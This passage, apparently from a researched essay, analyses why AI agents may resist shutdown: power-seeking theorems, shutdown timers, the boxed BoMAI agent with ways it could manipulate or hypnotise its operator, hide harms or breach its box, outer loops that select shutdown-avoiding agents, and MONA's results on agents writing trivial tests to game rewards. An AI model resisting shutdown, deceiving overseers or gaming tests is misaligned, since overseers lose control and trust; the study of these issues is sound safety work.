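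A higher discount factor adds more distant states to the count. With γ at 0.95, the count includes any state that the agent can reach within 59 steps and then stay in forever.

### The same rewards, counted once or forever

If we raise the other state's reward from 0.05 to 0.2, the agent's choice depends on how long shutdown pays.

| Rewards | Shut down, paid once | Shut down, paid forever | Stay on |
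|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown 0.9, other state 0.2 | 0.9 | 18 | 2.05 |
| After the swap: shutdown 0.2, other state 0.9 | 0.2 | 4 | 9.23 |

In the first row, the agent stays on if the shutdown state gives reward once and shuts down if that state gives reward forever. The environment and the list of rewards are the same in both cases.

We can measure how much this matters using the robot at the junction, with γ set to 0.95 and random rewards between 0 and 1.

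| Rooms besides shutdown | Chance it shuts down, paid forever | Chance it shuts down, paid once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 40 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 32,000 |

With a single room, the robot has no more places to end up if it stays on than if it shuts down, so the fall from 1 in 2 to 1 in 40 comes entirely from stopping the reward after shutdown. An agent in these models can therefore have two reasons to avoid shutdown. Staying on gives it more places to choose from, and it receives reward for longer. Turner and colleagues isolate the first reason, while Krakovna and Kramar's set-up includes both.

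Repeating the shutdown reward forever also makes the swap less reliable. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 0.9 and the state that the agent can revisit every second step has a reward of 0.6. If the shutdown reward repeats forever, shutdown is worth 18 and staying on is worth about 6.2. After the swap, shutdown is worth 12 and staying on is worth only 9.2, so the agent shuts down in both cases. A higher discount factor wouldn't help, because the agent can never spend more than about half its time in the other state. The swap still works for any state that the agent can enter at the next step and never has to leave. Krakovna and Kramar's conclusion would therefore still hold if the shutdown reward repeated forever, but n would be smaller.

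Neither counting a shutdown state's reward once nor counting it forever is a mistake. Krakovna and Kramar's agent has a while-running objective, plus one last reward when it reaches shutdown. They also assume that no reward is negative, because repeated negative rewards could give the agent a reason to shut down. Their description of a goal as a set of favoured and disfavoured outcomes fits this objective less well, because outcomes often last. If an agent favours a tidy office and is switched off in one, the office may well be tidy the next day too, and an objective that counts this would keep adding reward after shutdown.

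In the example, a single final reward of 18 would have the same effect as a reward of 0.9 at every step. But the swap would then give the other state a reward of 18 for each visit, and there would be little reason to think the agent was equally likely to have learned this goal.

### One state for every aftermath

A shutdown state that gives reward forever is still a single state standing for everything that could follow shutdown, like the textbook terminal state. The agent would therefore never have a reason to prepare for its shutdown, whatever its goal, even though the endless reward makes its objective look like one that counts the whole history.

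The counting argument gives a different result if the agent can choose between aftermaths. Suppose the robot at the junction can put the office into any of seven arrangements, including the present one, before it shuts down, and the office then stays that way. With the three rooms where the robot can keep running, there are ten possible outcomes, and under random rewards each is equally likely to be the best.

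| What the robot does | Share of goals |
|---|---|
| Keeps running forever | 30% |
| Shuts down immediately | 10% |
| Rearranges the office, then shuts down | 60% |

The robot avoids immediate shutdown under 90% of the goals, but it ends up switched off under 70% of them. The theorem about any single shutdown state still holds, but it no longer implies that the robot will usually keep running. The delay is still a problem for operators who want the robot off now, particularly if it changes the office in ways they dislike before it shuts down.

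Turner and colleagues give a similarly structured example, the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state that displays the final configuration, so different deaths can lead to different terminal states. Turner and colleagues claim only that avoiding immediate death is better for most goals. Some of those goals might involve dying later, with the maze in a particular arrangement.

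It also matters whether the agent controls which aftermath it gets. If shutdown leads to one of several worlds at random, the value of shutdown is the average of their rewards, which is less likely to be extreme than a single reward. With three rooms and rewards between 0 and 1, shutdown has a 25% chance of being the best option if there is one possible aftermath. The chance falls to about 19% with two equally likely aftermaths, and towards 12.5% as the number grows. This uncertainty would therefore make the robot more likely to stay on, even if the possible aftermaths were no worse on average.

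*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) represents shutdown as a set of "safe states" that the agent can't leave. The modeller can decide which states belong in the set and could, for example, require that the agent has shut down without creating any remote subagents. The set can therefore distinguish shutdowns by what happens afterward, although Gunter and colleagues admit that subagent creation may be hard to quantify in practice.

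### How much training leaves open

Thorstad objects to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. In his example, a decent person finds somebody's pet albino snake unattended and walks away, though they have never been in this situation before. Pointing out that they could also steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children hardly changes the chance that they will walk away, whereas the assumption implies that each extra option would lower it.

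Thorstad argues that current AI systems are more like the decent person. They learn to recognise features that many situations share, such as theft, and respond to them in new cases. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar situations may honour them in an unfamiliar one, especially when the request is urgent and comes with good reasons.

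He made a related criticism of Turner and colleagues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Their theorem assumes almost nothing about the people who design the agent, so we can learn little from it about what will happen when designers use their judgement. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner himself has also become more critical of the work. In a 2023 note on his post about it, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he wrote that the post's narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning.

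The CoinRun example partly supports both sides. Training left the agent's goal open, and the agent learned the wrong one. But the goal it learned, running to the end of the level, was simple and closely related to the intended one. An agent with random rewards for unfamiliar states would have had no particular reason to go there.

Some of the disagreement is about how unfamiliar the new situation is. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't reach any state it saw in training, while Gunter and colleagues study environments that differ only slightly from the original. They start with an environment where every policy close enough to optimal shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, policies even closer to optimal shut down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided that they don't "play dead" by going to a state that closely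 resembles shutdown but that they can leave. This supports Thorstad's view for small changes to the environment, but it doesn't cover an agent whose learned goal differs from the one in the analysis, as happened in CoinRun.

One reply to Thorstad is that the goals needn't be exactly equally likely. If there are nine states to swap with, training would have to make each goal that favours shutdown 81 times as likely as each of its counterparts to give a 90% chance that the agent shuts down. Training might well manage this, since a decent person is far more than 81 times as likely to walk away from the snake as to steal it. The number nine is also partly the modeller's choice, because dividing one room into two would raise it without changing the agent.

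A better reply drops the random draw and considers what the agent has learned about shutdown. Thorstad accepts that current training may include little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, and he supports including more of both. An agent may have been rewarded thousands of times for finishing tasks and almost never for stopping when asked. If it generalises sensibly from that experience, it may try to finish its task in a new situation too, and it will then avoid a shutdown that would leave the task unfinished. So even if Thorstad is right that training shapes behaviour in new situations, the agent may still resist shutdown because of what its training contained.

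## Objectives that end at a fixed time: a shutdown timer and a boxed episodic agent

The power-seeking theorems mostly concern agents that can keep earning reward indefinitely. Even a small chance of early shutdown puts a very large amount of future reward at risk for such an agent. A designer can reduce that amount by setting a date after which the task no longer earns reward.

### Rewards that follow the calendar

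Theorists usually give an agent the same reward function at every step and discount later rewards by a constant factor, partly because other ways of weighting delays can make an agent undo its own plans. Suppose the widget-maker always counts only today and the next three days. On day 1 it gives day 5 no weight, so it would accept one extra widget now in exchange for losing its machine on day 5. On day 2 it counts day 5 and would give up widgets to cancel the deal.

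An agent that counts days 1 to 4 of the calendar doesn't have this problem. It weights outcomes by their date instead of by how far away they are, so it ranks the same two plans the same way whenever it considers them. It needs only a clock and a finite total. An agent with a rolling four-day window also always has more days to protect, because the window moves forward each day.

Because the weights belong to dates, a designer can join two reward functions at a chosen date D. The first, R, applies up to D, and the second, S, applies from then until some later date E:

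R(1) + … + R(D) + S(D + 1) + … + S(E)

The agent maximises the whole sum from the start, so on day 1 it takes into account what will count on day D + 1. To make a shutdown timer, the designer has R reward the task and S give zero if the agent has shut down or a large penalty if it is still running.

A deadline alone wouldn't make the agent stop. If nothing after D counts, every action after D is equally good, including continuing the task or acting at random, so S includes a penalty that makes stopping the best choice.

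The penalty limits the probability of overrunning but does not by itself reduce it to zero. Suppose the task rewards are never negative and add up to at most M, and the penalty is k times M. A plan that is certain to stop in time scores at least zero, while a plan that overruns with probability q scores at most M − qkM. If a plan that is certain to stop in time exists, the best plan therefore has q no higher than 1/k. A penalty of twice the maximum task reward still allows a 50% chance of overrunning. Certainty requires the stronger assumption that the agent can always finish with a reliable shutdown without giving up any task reward, which is close to true for a robot with a good power switch.

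The change from R to S depends only on the date, so this is a timer rather than a button. In the shutdown-button model of Soares and colleagues, the change depends on whether somebody presses the button, so the agent may gain by encouraging or preventing the press. With a timer, the agent can't move day D. Turning back its own clock wouldn't help either, because the penalty depends on the real date, and an agent that judges the plan by its current objective would expect to incur it.

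The drawback is that the operators have no control over the agent once it is running. If they notice on day 2 that it is doing the wrong thing, the timer gives it no reason to let them intervene. The timer is useful for limiting how long the agent pursues its objective, but it does little to make the agent accept correction.

### Counting only days 1 to 4

In the widget factory, suppose only days 1 to 4 count. The agent scores 9 if it runs for all four, and switching it off at the end of day 4 doesn't lower that score. It has no reason to service the machine that day, because the widgets the machine would make later don't count.

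Now suppose the agent knows that the owners will switch it off at the end of day 2. If it services the machine that day, the machine makes two widgets on each of days 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 6. If it doesn't, the total is 3. The agent therefore services the machine, and the early shutdown reduces the total by 3, from 9 to 6.

| Shutdown, known in advance | Loss, while-running | Loss, whole-history | Loss, deadline of day 4 |
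|---|---|---|---|
| End of day 2 | 24 | 9 | 3 |
| End of day 3 | 21 | 8 | 2 |
| End of day 4 | 18 | 7 | 0 |

With the deadline, the agent's objective no longer counts days 5 to 10, so the loss from a shutdown on day 2 falls from 24 or 9 widgets to 3. The agent would still give up almost three widgets to prevent that shutdown. If the owners gave no warning, it couldn't service the machine first and would lose 6.

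Whether a loss of this size leads to resistance depends on how long resistance takes. Suppose a robot has ten minutes to fold laundry. If taking over the world would take at least a day, the robot has no reason to start. But suppose it could make itself safe from interference in two minutes. That would use up a fifth of its folding time, which is worthwhile if it otherwise faces more than a 20% chance of losing the whole ten minutes. If an interruption would come halfway through and cost it only five minutes, the chance would have to exceed 40%. An agent with an endless future might make the same trade even if the chance of interruption were one in a million.

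A short deadline therefore protects people only from plans that take longer than the deadline allows. It also limits the work the agent can do. An agent with enough time and ability to carry out a world-changing project could probably also take control, and it might want to keep control until day D so that nobody could interfere with the project.

### Reasons to act past the deadline

The timer makes the agent care about one fact after day D, which is whether it is still running. An agent that isn't sure its shutdown will work may therefore want to influence what happens after that day. It could build a second system to switch the agent off if the first attempt fails.

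A modest penalty makes this less attractive. If the penalty is 20 widgets and the switch fails 1% of the time, the expected loss is 0.2 widgets, which isn't worth giving up an hour of widget-making to avoid. But an agent may finish its task early. It then has nothing better to do with the remaining hours, so avoiding a loss of even 0.2 widgets is a reason to start building. One suggested fix is to have the agent use as little energy as possible once it has achieved the best available score. This would probably discourage it from building the second system, but only if it treats 99% reliability as good enough.

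Uncertainty about the date causes a similar problem. Suppose the widget-maker thinks there is a 10% chance that its clock is wrong and the deadline has already passed. Working another day adds three widgets to its total if the clock is right, or 2.7 on average. A penalty of 20 for working past the deadline subtracts 2 on average, so the agent keeps working. A penalty of 30 subtracts 3, so it stops, probably a day too early. With no penalty, the agent would never have a reason to stop, since there would always be some chance that the work still counted.

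The timer also covers only the agent itself. If the widget-maker builds a helper on day 2, it gains nothing by giving the helper a timer too. Leaving the timer out might save a little work, as leaving out the stop function does in the heavy machinery example.

Other agents may give the laundry robot a positive reason to build something that lasts. Someone with long-term plans might offer to help with the laundry in return for a machine that will gather resources for years. The robot doesn't care what happens next week, so it could accept the offer even if the machine would later cause harm. This is a serious objection to the timer, which does nothing to prevent such trades. A chain of agents with short deadlines could produce much the same effect by trading with each other, even if none of them had long-term plans. An objective that rewards imitating a person raises a related problem, since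 people make plans that last for decades and a good imitation might include them.

Operators could keep each period short and review the agent's work before granting another. The deadline stays in force only if the agent's objective in one period gives no credit for what happens in the next. If the widget-maker's objective also counted days 5 to 8 whenever the owners renewed its contract, the agent would have a reason to seek renewal by influencing the review.

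### A room with one door

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a physical barrier with a time-limited objective. They start from the premise that a very capable reward-maximiser, such as AIXI, would try to take control of whatever supplies its reward, because if it could overpower everyone who might interfere, it could give itself the highest reward for the rest of its life. They design an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), that would gain no reward from this plan.

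BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints some text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts m steps. At step j, BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of:

r(j) + r(j + 1) + … + r(m)

This sum excludes rewards from later episodes. No information can leave the room while its only door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the computer first completes the episode by recording a reward of 0 and an empty reply for every remaining step. The next episode starts only when an operator comes back and the door locks again.

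BoMAI acts again after an episode ends, so the end of an episode isn't a shutdown in the sense used here. But BoMAI's objective counts only the current episode's rewards. It can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, and by then those rewards are fixed, so power over the outside world would come too late to increase them.

This argument needs both the box and the objective. Even inside the box, BoMAI with a long-term objective could spend today's episode persuading the operator to do something outside that would raise its rewards next month. With an internet connection and no box, it could seek power outside and use it before the episode ended. BoMAI has no use for the outside world only because the box prevents it from affecting anything there until the episode is over.

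The walls therefore have to hold until the episode is over. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and another concrete box with a cage that blocks radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the computer's memory is erased and explosives destroy the whole installation, killing the operator. Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could afford it. They also consider whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, but a person stops only about one every few years.

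The post *How BoMAI Might fail* notes that the computer sits in the inner concrete wall, with no vacuum between it and the operator. A manipulated operator might dig through to the hardware, or the computer might vibrate its cooling fans to loosen the connection to a pressure sensor. These particular attacks are far-fetched, but if any such attack succeeded during an episode, it could increase BoMAI's reward before the episode ended, and the argument for BoMAI's lack of ambition would no longer apply.

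### What BoMAI has to believe

Outside power is useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI must also expect this, because an agent acts on its beliefs. BoMAI begins with a prior, which assigns a weight to each of an enormous collection of predictive programs called world-models, and it updates these weights on experience, as AIXI does. Unlike AIXI, it picks the most probable model at the start of each episode and plans as if that model were true.

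Cohen and colleagues compare two models that fit every reward BoMAI has received. In one, the reward is the number the operator enters, and in the other it is the number stored in a certain memory cell. Under the second model, BoMAI might trick the operator into starting a process outside the box that would eventually alter the cell and so raise the rewards of an episode that had already ended. As long as nobody has tampered with the memory, BoMAI can't tell from its observations which model is correct.

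The prior has to break the tie. Cohen and colleagues give each world-model two scratchpads. During an episode it can use only a small one, with space for ℓ symbols, and between episodes it can use an unlimited one. They multiply the model's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, once for each space on the small scratchpad.

A model in which the outside world can't affect this episode's rewards can simulate the outside world after the episode, on the large scratchpad. A model in which those rewards depend on later tampering has to compute the outside events before it can output the reward, so it needs more space on the small scratchpad. If it needs ten more spaces and β is 0.5, its weight falls by a factor of about 1,000. If β is 0.1, the factor is ten billion. Further experience doesn't undo this penalty, because the two models predict the same observations. BoMAI plans with only one model,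 so the less probable of the two has no effect on its plans.

In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) also penalise the number of internal states a program has. Otherwise, a model could use less of the scratchpad by storing information in its states. Doubling the number of states adds the same penalty as using one more space on the scratchpad.

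### The theorems and their assumptions

BoMAI also has to learn to do something useful, so in some episodes a human mentor, separate from the operator, chooses all the actions while BoMAI watches. The chance of this is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn from the episode, up to 100%. BoMAI therefore doesn't need to explore on its own, which could be dangerous for an agent that was curious about everything.

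The first four theorems concern its abilities:

- Theorem 1: the squares of the probabilities of calling in the mentor have a finite expected sum. BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and it relies on the mentor less and less.
- Theorems 2 and 3: its predictions approach the true probabilities, both for what happens when the mentor acts and for what happens when it follows its own plans.
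- Theorem 4: in the long run, it earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

These results assume that the true world and the mentor's true way of choosing actions are both among the possibilities BoMAI considers. To meet this assumption, BoMAI would have to simulate the whole world many times, so nobody could build it as described. Cohen and colleagues offer it as a theoretical model for designs that people could build.

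Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts correspond to some feature of the real world that the agent's actions in the current episode can't affect through the outside world. Their safety result, Theorem 5, is that as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI always plans with a benign model from some episode onwards approaches 1.

The proof combines three claims. First, the model that BoMAI uses eventually becomes very accurate at predicting the results of the actions BoMAI takes. Second, with a small enough β, this model probably uses no more space than a perfectly accurate one needs. Third, any model that is very accurate but not benign uses more space than that. If all three are true, the model that BoMAI uses must be benign. Cohen and colleagues prove the first two but assume the third, which they call the Space Requirements Assumption.

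They looked for evidence on a public leaderboard of programs that had learned simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft. For each of ten tasks, they took the smallest neural network that had scored above the median. They roughly measured the network's memory by the width of its widest hidden layer, and measured the environment's size by the number of variables describing the task's state. The widest layer had a width of 20 for a task with 2 variables, 64 and 128 for tasks with 8, and 400 and 1,600 for tasks with 24.

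The trend fits the assumption, but it is weak evidence, and Cohen and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The two largest networks dealt with states of the same size, so width also depends on how hard a task is. Programmers also often choose the width by habit. The main weakness is that a network that balances a pole chooses actions, while the assumption is about programs that predict the world almost perfectly. Comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, as Cohen and colleagues suggest, would be a closer test.

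A harsher penalty on space makes an ambitious model less likely, but it also reduces the prior weight of the true model. The bound in Theorem 1 grows as that weight shrinks, so BoMAI may need its mentor for longer.

The theorem doesn't give the date by which BoMAI becomes safe. *How BoMAI Might fail* describes a hypothetical agent that repeatedly plans to take over the world after the episode ends, and an angel that stops the plan each time. The agent would eventually learn that these plans don't raise its reward and give them up, so the angel would have to stop only a finite number of them. No such angel exists, so the first attempt might succeed.

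In the comments on Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point about an earlier version of the proof, arguing that a guarantee about the long run could follow from trial and error alone. Cohen replied that his proof doesn't depend on BoMAI trying anything dangerous, because the prior rules out the bad models without a test. That is an advantage over the agent with the angel, but the theorem still doesn't cover an initial period.

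Cohen and colleagues expect that period to be safe too, because they think BoMAI will quickly learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. They expect it to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. I find this plausible for the rule about the door, but less reassuring about the memory cell, because seeing zero reward after the door opens doesn't teach BoMAI that rewards it has already received can't change.

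### When the operator wants to leave

BoMAI gets zero reward for the remaining steps if the operator leaves early, so it has an incentive to keep the operator inside. If 50 steps remain and it expects a reward of 0.8 at each, opening the door lowers its expected total reward by 40. The agent in the widget factory has the same incentive, because its deadline removes any reason to care about day 5 but leaves a reason to prevent a shutdown on day 2.

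Wei Dai, another commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, gave the example of an operator who describes symptoms and asks whether the symptoms need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI does better by answering no, because a truthful answer would send the operator out of the room. Cohen replied that BoMAI can only do tasks that the operator can reward without leaving. BoMAI tries to give an answer that earns a high reward inside the room, whether or not the answer is true.

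That describes the limitation correctly, but it doesn't help the operator. BoMAI has the same incentive to hide a ventilation fault or play down a warning, and any harm that appears after the episode does not reduce its reward.

Setting the reward range from −1 to 0 would reverse the incentive rather than remove it, as it does with AIXI's death, and BoMAI would try to make the operator leave. A designer could instead fill the unused steps with the average reward so far. BoMAI would then lose little reward from the operator's exit in an ordinary episode, but after an unusually good start it would benefit if the operator left before the average fell.

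### What BoMAI may do inside the room

Nothing in the objective protects the operator's judgement. Dai thought it more than 90% likely that, with long enough conversations, the best way to earn reward would be hypnosis or something like it. He was more worried that BoMAI would persuade the operator to adopt a worldview in which BoMAI deserved the highest reward. Cohen originally called the agent "benign" but changed the word to "unambitious" after Dai objected that a benign agent shouldn't hack its operator's mind.

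Cohen thought people could deal with such failures as they arose. For example, a second operator, whose only power is to end the episode, could watch the first for signs of hypnosis. Dai replied that if people keep blocking one kind of manipulation and trying again, they are more likely to eventually meet a kind that does lasting damage.

Cohen and Dai mainly disagree about what happens after the operator goes home. BoMAI has no incentive to spread an idea outside, but the operator might spread it anyway. *How BoMAI Might fail* gives the example of a very convincing argument that humans should do whatever AIs want. Cohen thinks that extinction or a ruined civilisation would be a surprising result, and that surprising results are unlikely unless something is aiming at them. Dai worries that an idea can be harmful even if nobody designed it to be.

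I think Cohen is right that an accidental catastrophe is much less likely than a planned one. But the effects inside and outside the room are correlated. An idea that makes someone give BoMAI the maximum reward at every step for hours has to be moving and hard to question, and people tend to pass on ideas like that.

BoMAI could also threaten that something terrible will happen in the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, whether or not the operator knows it, so it can't cause harm there if the operator does nothing with its output. They add that threatening an existential catastrophe probably isn't BoMAI's most credible option.

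The reply works, but it defeats the purpose of building BoMAI, which is to use its answers. In Cohen's example, a cancer researcher goes in to ask for a research proposal and then tests it outside. A researcher who does nothing with the proposal is safe from threats but gets no benefit from it.

The same example shows how the outside world can still matter to BoMAI. The researcher gives a high reward because they expect the proposal to work, so BoMAI has a reason to raise that expectation. It has no reason to offer a proposal that would actually work, except where such a proposal is easier to defend. Christiano objected that the system produces answers that look good instead of answers that are good, and that people who relied on it would fall behind rivals with less restricted AI advisers.

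Cohen and colleagues suggest that when a proposal fails, a team that understands the problem better can ask for a new one, and in the next episode ask for the best argument against it. They also describe a version with two agents in the room, one rewarded if the operator decides on "yes" and the other if the operator decides on "no". Each agent therefore has a reason to expose the other's bad arguments. Both lose if the door opens before the debate ends, so neither can gain by arranging for somebody outside to settle it.

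Another version in the 2021 paper uses facts about the outside world without giving the agent a reason to change them. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of an event and enters a probability that it will happen. The agent's score is the logarithm of that probability if the event happens, and the logarithm of one minus that probability if it doesn't. If the operator enters 90%, the agent scores about −0.1 if the event happens and −2.3 if it doesn't. The agent therefore does best by giving the operator information that improves their predictions.

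Whether the event happens may be settled long after the episode, so this objective does count something that happens after the episode ends. Cohen and colleagues keep the agent from trying to bring the event about by making it predict the record of outcomes as though its own actions had no effect on that record. This protection depends entirely on what the agent believes. They note that without the box, the agent would still have a reason to gain power and replace the operator with something better at predicting.

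### Harm after the score is final

An agent with no stake in the future has one less reason to seize control of it, but also one less reason to leave it in good condition. Suppose the widget-maker can run its machine too fast on day 4, which produces one extra widget but makes the machine explode on day 5. With a deadline of day 4, the agent scores 10 instead of 9 by doing this, so it runs the machine too fast. If the objective counted all ten days and the agent expected to keep running, it wouldn't do this, because losing two widgets a day from day 5 onwards would reduce its total from 27 to 16.

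The deadline agent's objective places no value on the explosion itself. The agent would accept any amount of damage on day 5 for one widget on day 4, but it would also accept a safer method that produced the same widget. BoMAI is similarly indifferent between two treatments that the operator finds equally convincing, even if one has fatal side effects in twenty years, and its algorithm breaks the tie arbitrarily.

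One remedy is to have someone inspect the machine on day 4 and deduct points for any damage they expect later. This works if the inspector predicts damage well, but the agent's score then depends on the prediction and not on the explosion, so the agent can score as well by hiding a crack as by avoiding one. BoMAI's operator has the same weakness.

The designer could instead let the objective count the later damage itself, for example by subtracting ten points if the machine explodes on any day up to day 10. The agent would then run the machine at a safe speed. But its score would also depend on who looks after the machine on days 5 to 10, so it might want to stay on to do that itself, or lock the factory so that nobody else could touch the controls.

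## Training agents not to look past the current step or episode

BoMAI plans with an objective that a designer wrote down, but developers can't write an objective directly into a neural network. They let the network act, then use the rewards it receives to adjust its parameters so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. To make a network ignore the future, they have to control which rewards count towards which actions.

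### Shortening the training signal

The simplest method is to set the discount factor γ to zero, so that only the next reward counts. Developers can also sum rewards only until the end of the episode, as BoMAI's objective does. Or they can let an episode run and then cut the record into shorter pieces before updating the network, so that rewards in one piece don't count towards actions in earlier pieces.

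Suppose an agent earns 0.2 for writing an outline and then 1 for writing a report based on it. Without discounting, ordinary training credits the outline with 1.2. If the developers split the training record between the two steps, the outline is credited with only 0.2, so the agent gets no extra credit for an outline that makes the report easier to fake.

If the agent in the widget factory had an objective that counted only the current day, it would lose nothing by being shut down at the end of any day. But given a daily choice between making one widget by hand and building the machine, it would make the widget every time and finish with 10 widgets instead of 27.

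A myopic training signal doesn't guarantee a myopic agent. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out that language models can write coherent paragraphs even though their training rewards them only for predicting the next fragment of text. They add that a model given a "character" by its developers may pursue strategies that its reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage. Removing the reward for a behaviour doesn't penalise it, so a model that already had a goal extending beyond the episode might keep it.

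### A game against one's past self

A training signal can reward effects beyond the current step or episode even if its designer didn't intend it to. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that can improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender could make its users easier to predict by driving away the unpredictable ones. They call an incentive "hidden" if acting on it would improve performance but the learner behaves as if it didn't exist, and they wanted to know which training methods keep such incentives hidden.

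One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it did last time and what it does now:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. With γ at zero, the agent should still defect, because the benefit of cooperating comes too late to count. It fails the test if it learns to cooperate.

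In the other test, the agent predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The best guess for each is zero, but if the agent guesses more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. A myopic learner shouldn't accept a worse score now to make its next prediction easier.

Simple learning algorithms passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the learners often failed the tests, although each still used a fully myopic learning algorithm.

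### What the outer loop selects

The outer loop scores each learner by its reward on the last step of an interval. On the last step of a ten-step interval, a learner that always cooperates earns 0 and one that always defects earns −0.5, so the loop copies the cooperator. Cooperation spreads through the population even though no individual update rewards it.

Surprisingly, this also happened when the interval was only one step. Suppose five agents are cooperating and one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 on its first defection, so the outer loop copies it over one of the cooperators. But each defector earns −0.5 from its second defection onwards, so the loop soon replaces both with cooperators. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop was relying on a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is now receiving the reward for it.

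They tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. To test whether correlation was enough without an outer loop, they used Q-learning with γ set to zero. In this setup, the agent averages the rewards that have followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. When it starts to defect, its first defection earns 0.5 and the next ones earn −0.5, so the average for defecting falls and the agent may return to cooperating.

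The Q-learning agents mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, and these failures persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The agents failed only when the researchers started them in a state that followed cooperation and gave them one artificial memory of a poorly rewarded defection. Without this setup, the agents always learned to defect. The experiment shows that setting γ to zero isn't always enough to prevent cooperation, but it doesn't show that Q-learning usually fails.

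Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of cooperating then goes to the next agent to arrive, and the outer loop may copy that agent instead. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and a one-step interval. With context swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time.

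Context swapping failed in a more complicated test. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article, where recommendations changed both users' interests and how often they visited. They trained 20 recommenders, and the outer loop selected the most accurate ones every ten steps. This selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made the mix of users and their interests change faster. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Context swapping didn't reduce it, perhaps because the copies of the site had become different enough to need different recommendations.

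An outer loop could favour avoiding shutdown in the same way. Suppose developers train a hundred agents with γ at zero and regularly copy those with the highest recent rewards. If rewards are positive and an agent earns nothing once it is off, the loop will tend to copy agents that stayed on. An agent that happened to make its off switch harder to reach would be copied more often, even if that behaviour never earned it a reward. Developers who compare several trained models and keep the one that achieves most over a month could create a similar pressure without an automated outer loop.

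### Supplying foresight through approval

A fully myopic agent is of little use for tasks in which early steps bring benefits only later. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) is a training method in which an overseer supplies the missing foresight. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high return through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps.

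In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + expected v(next state)

where v is the sum of the rewards the agent will go on to earn. MONA instead favours the action that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer gives it without seeing the action's consequences. The developers cut each episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and train the network on these steps as usual.

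Suppose an overseer in the widget factory expects the machine to make two widgets a day for nine days, and so gives the agent 18 points of approval for building it. Making a widget by hand scores 1, so the agent builds the machine. The agent doesn't need to value tomorrow's widgets to do this, and it keeps the approval even if the machine breaks down overnight.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not any later state or reward (Theorem 3.1). An ordinary agent has an incentive to control later states and rewards too. The MONA agent can therefore gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, but it gains nothing from setting up a trick that will raise its reward several steps later.

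### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same feedback.

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but it wasn't told to consider how much of the problem the tests covered. The agent's reward for the code depended mainly on the fraction of its own tests that the code passed.

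After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, for example, it tested only an already sorted list and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten training runs with each method, MONA agents earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

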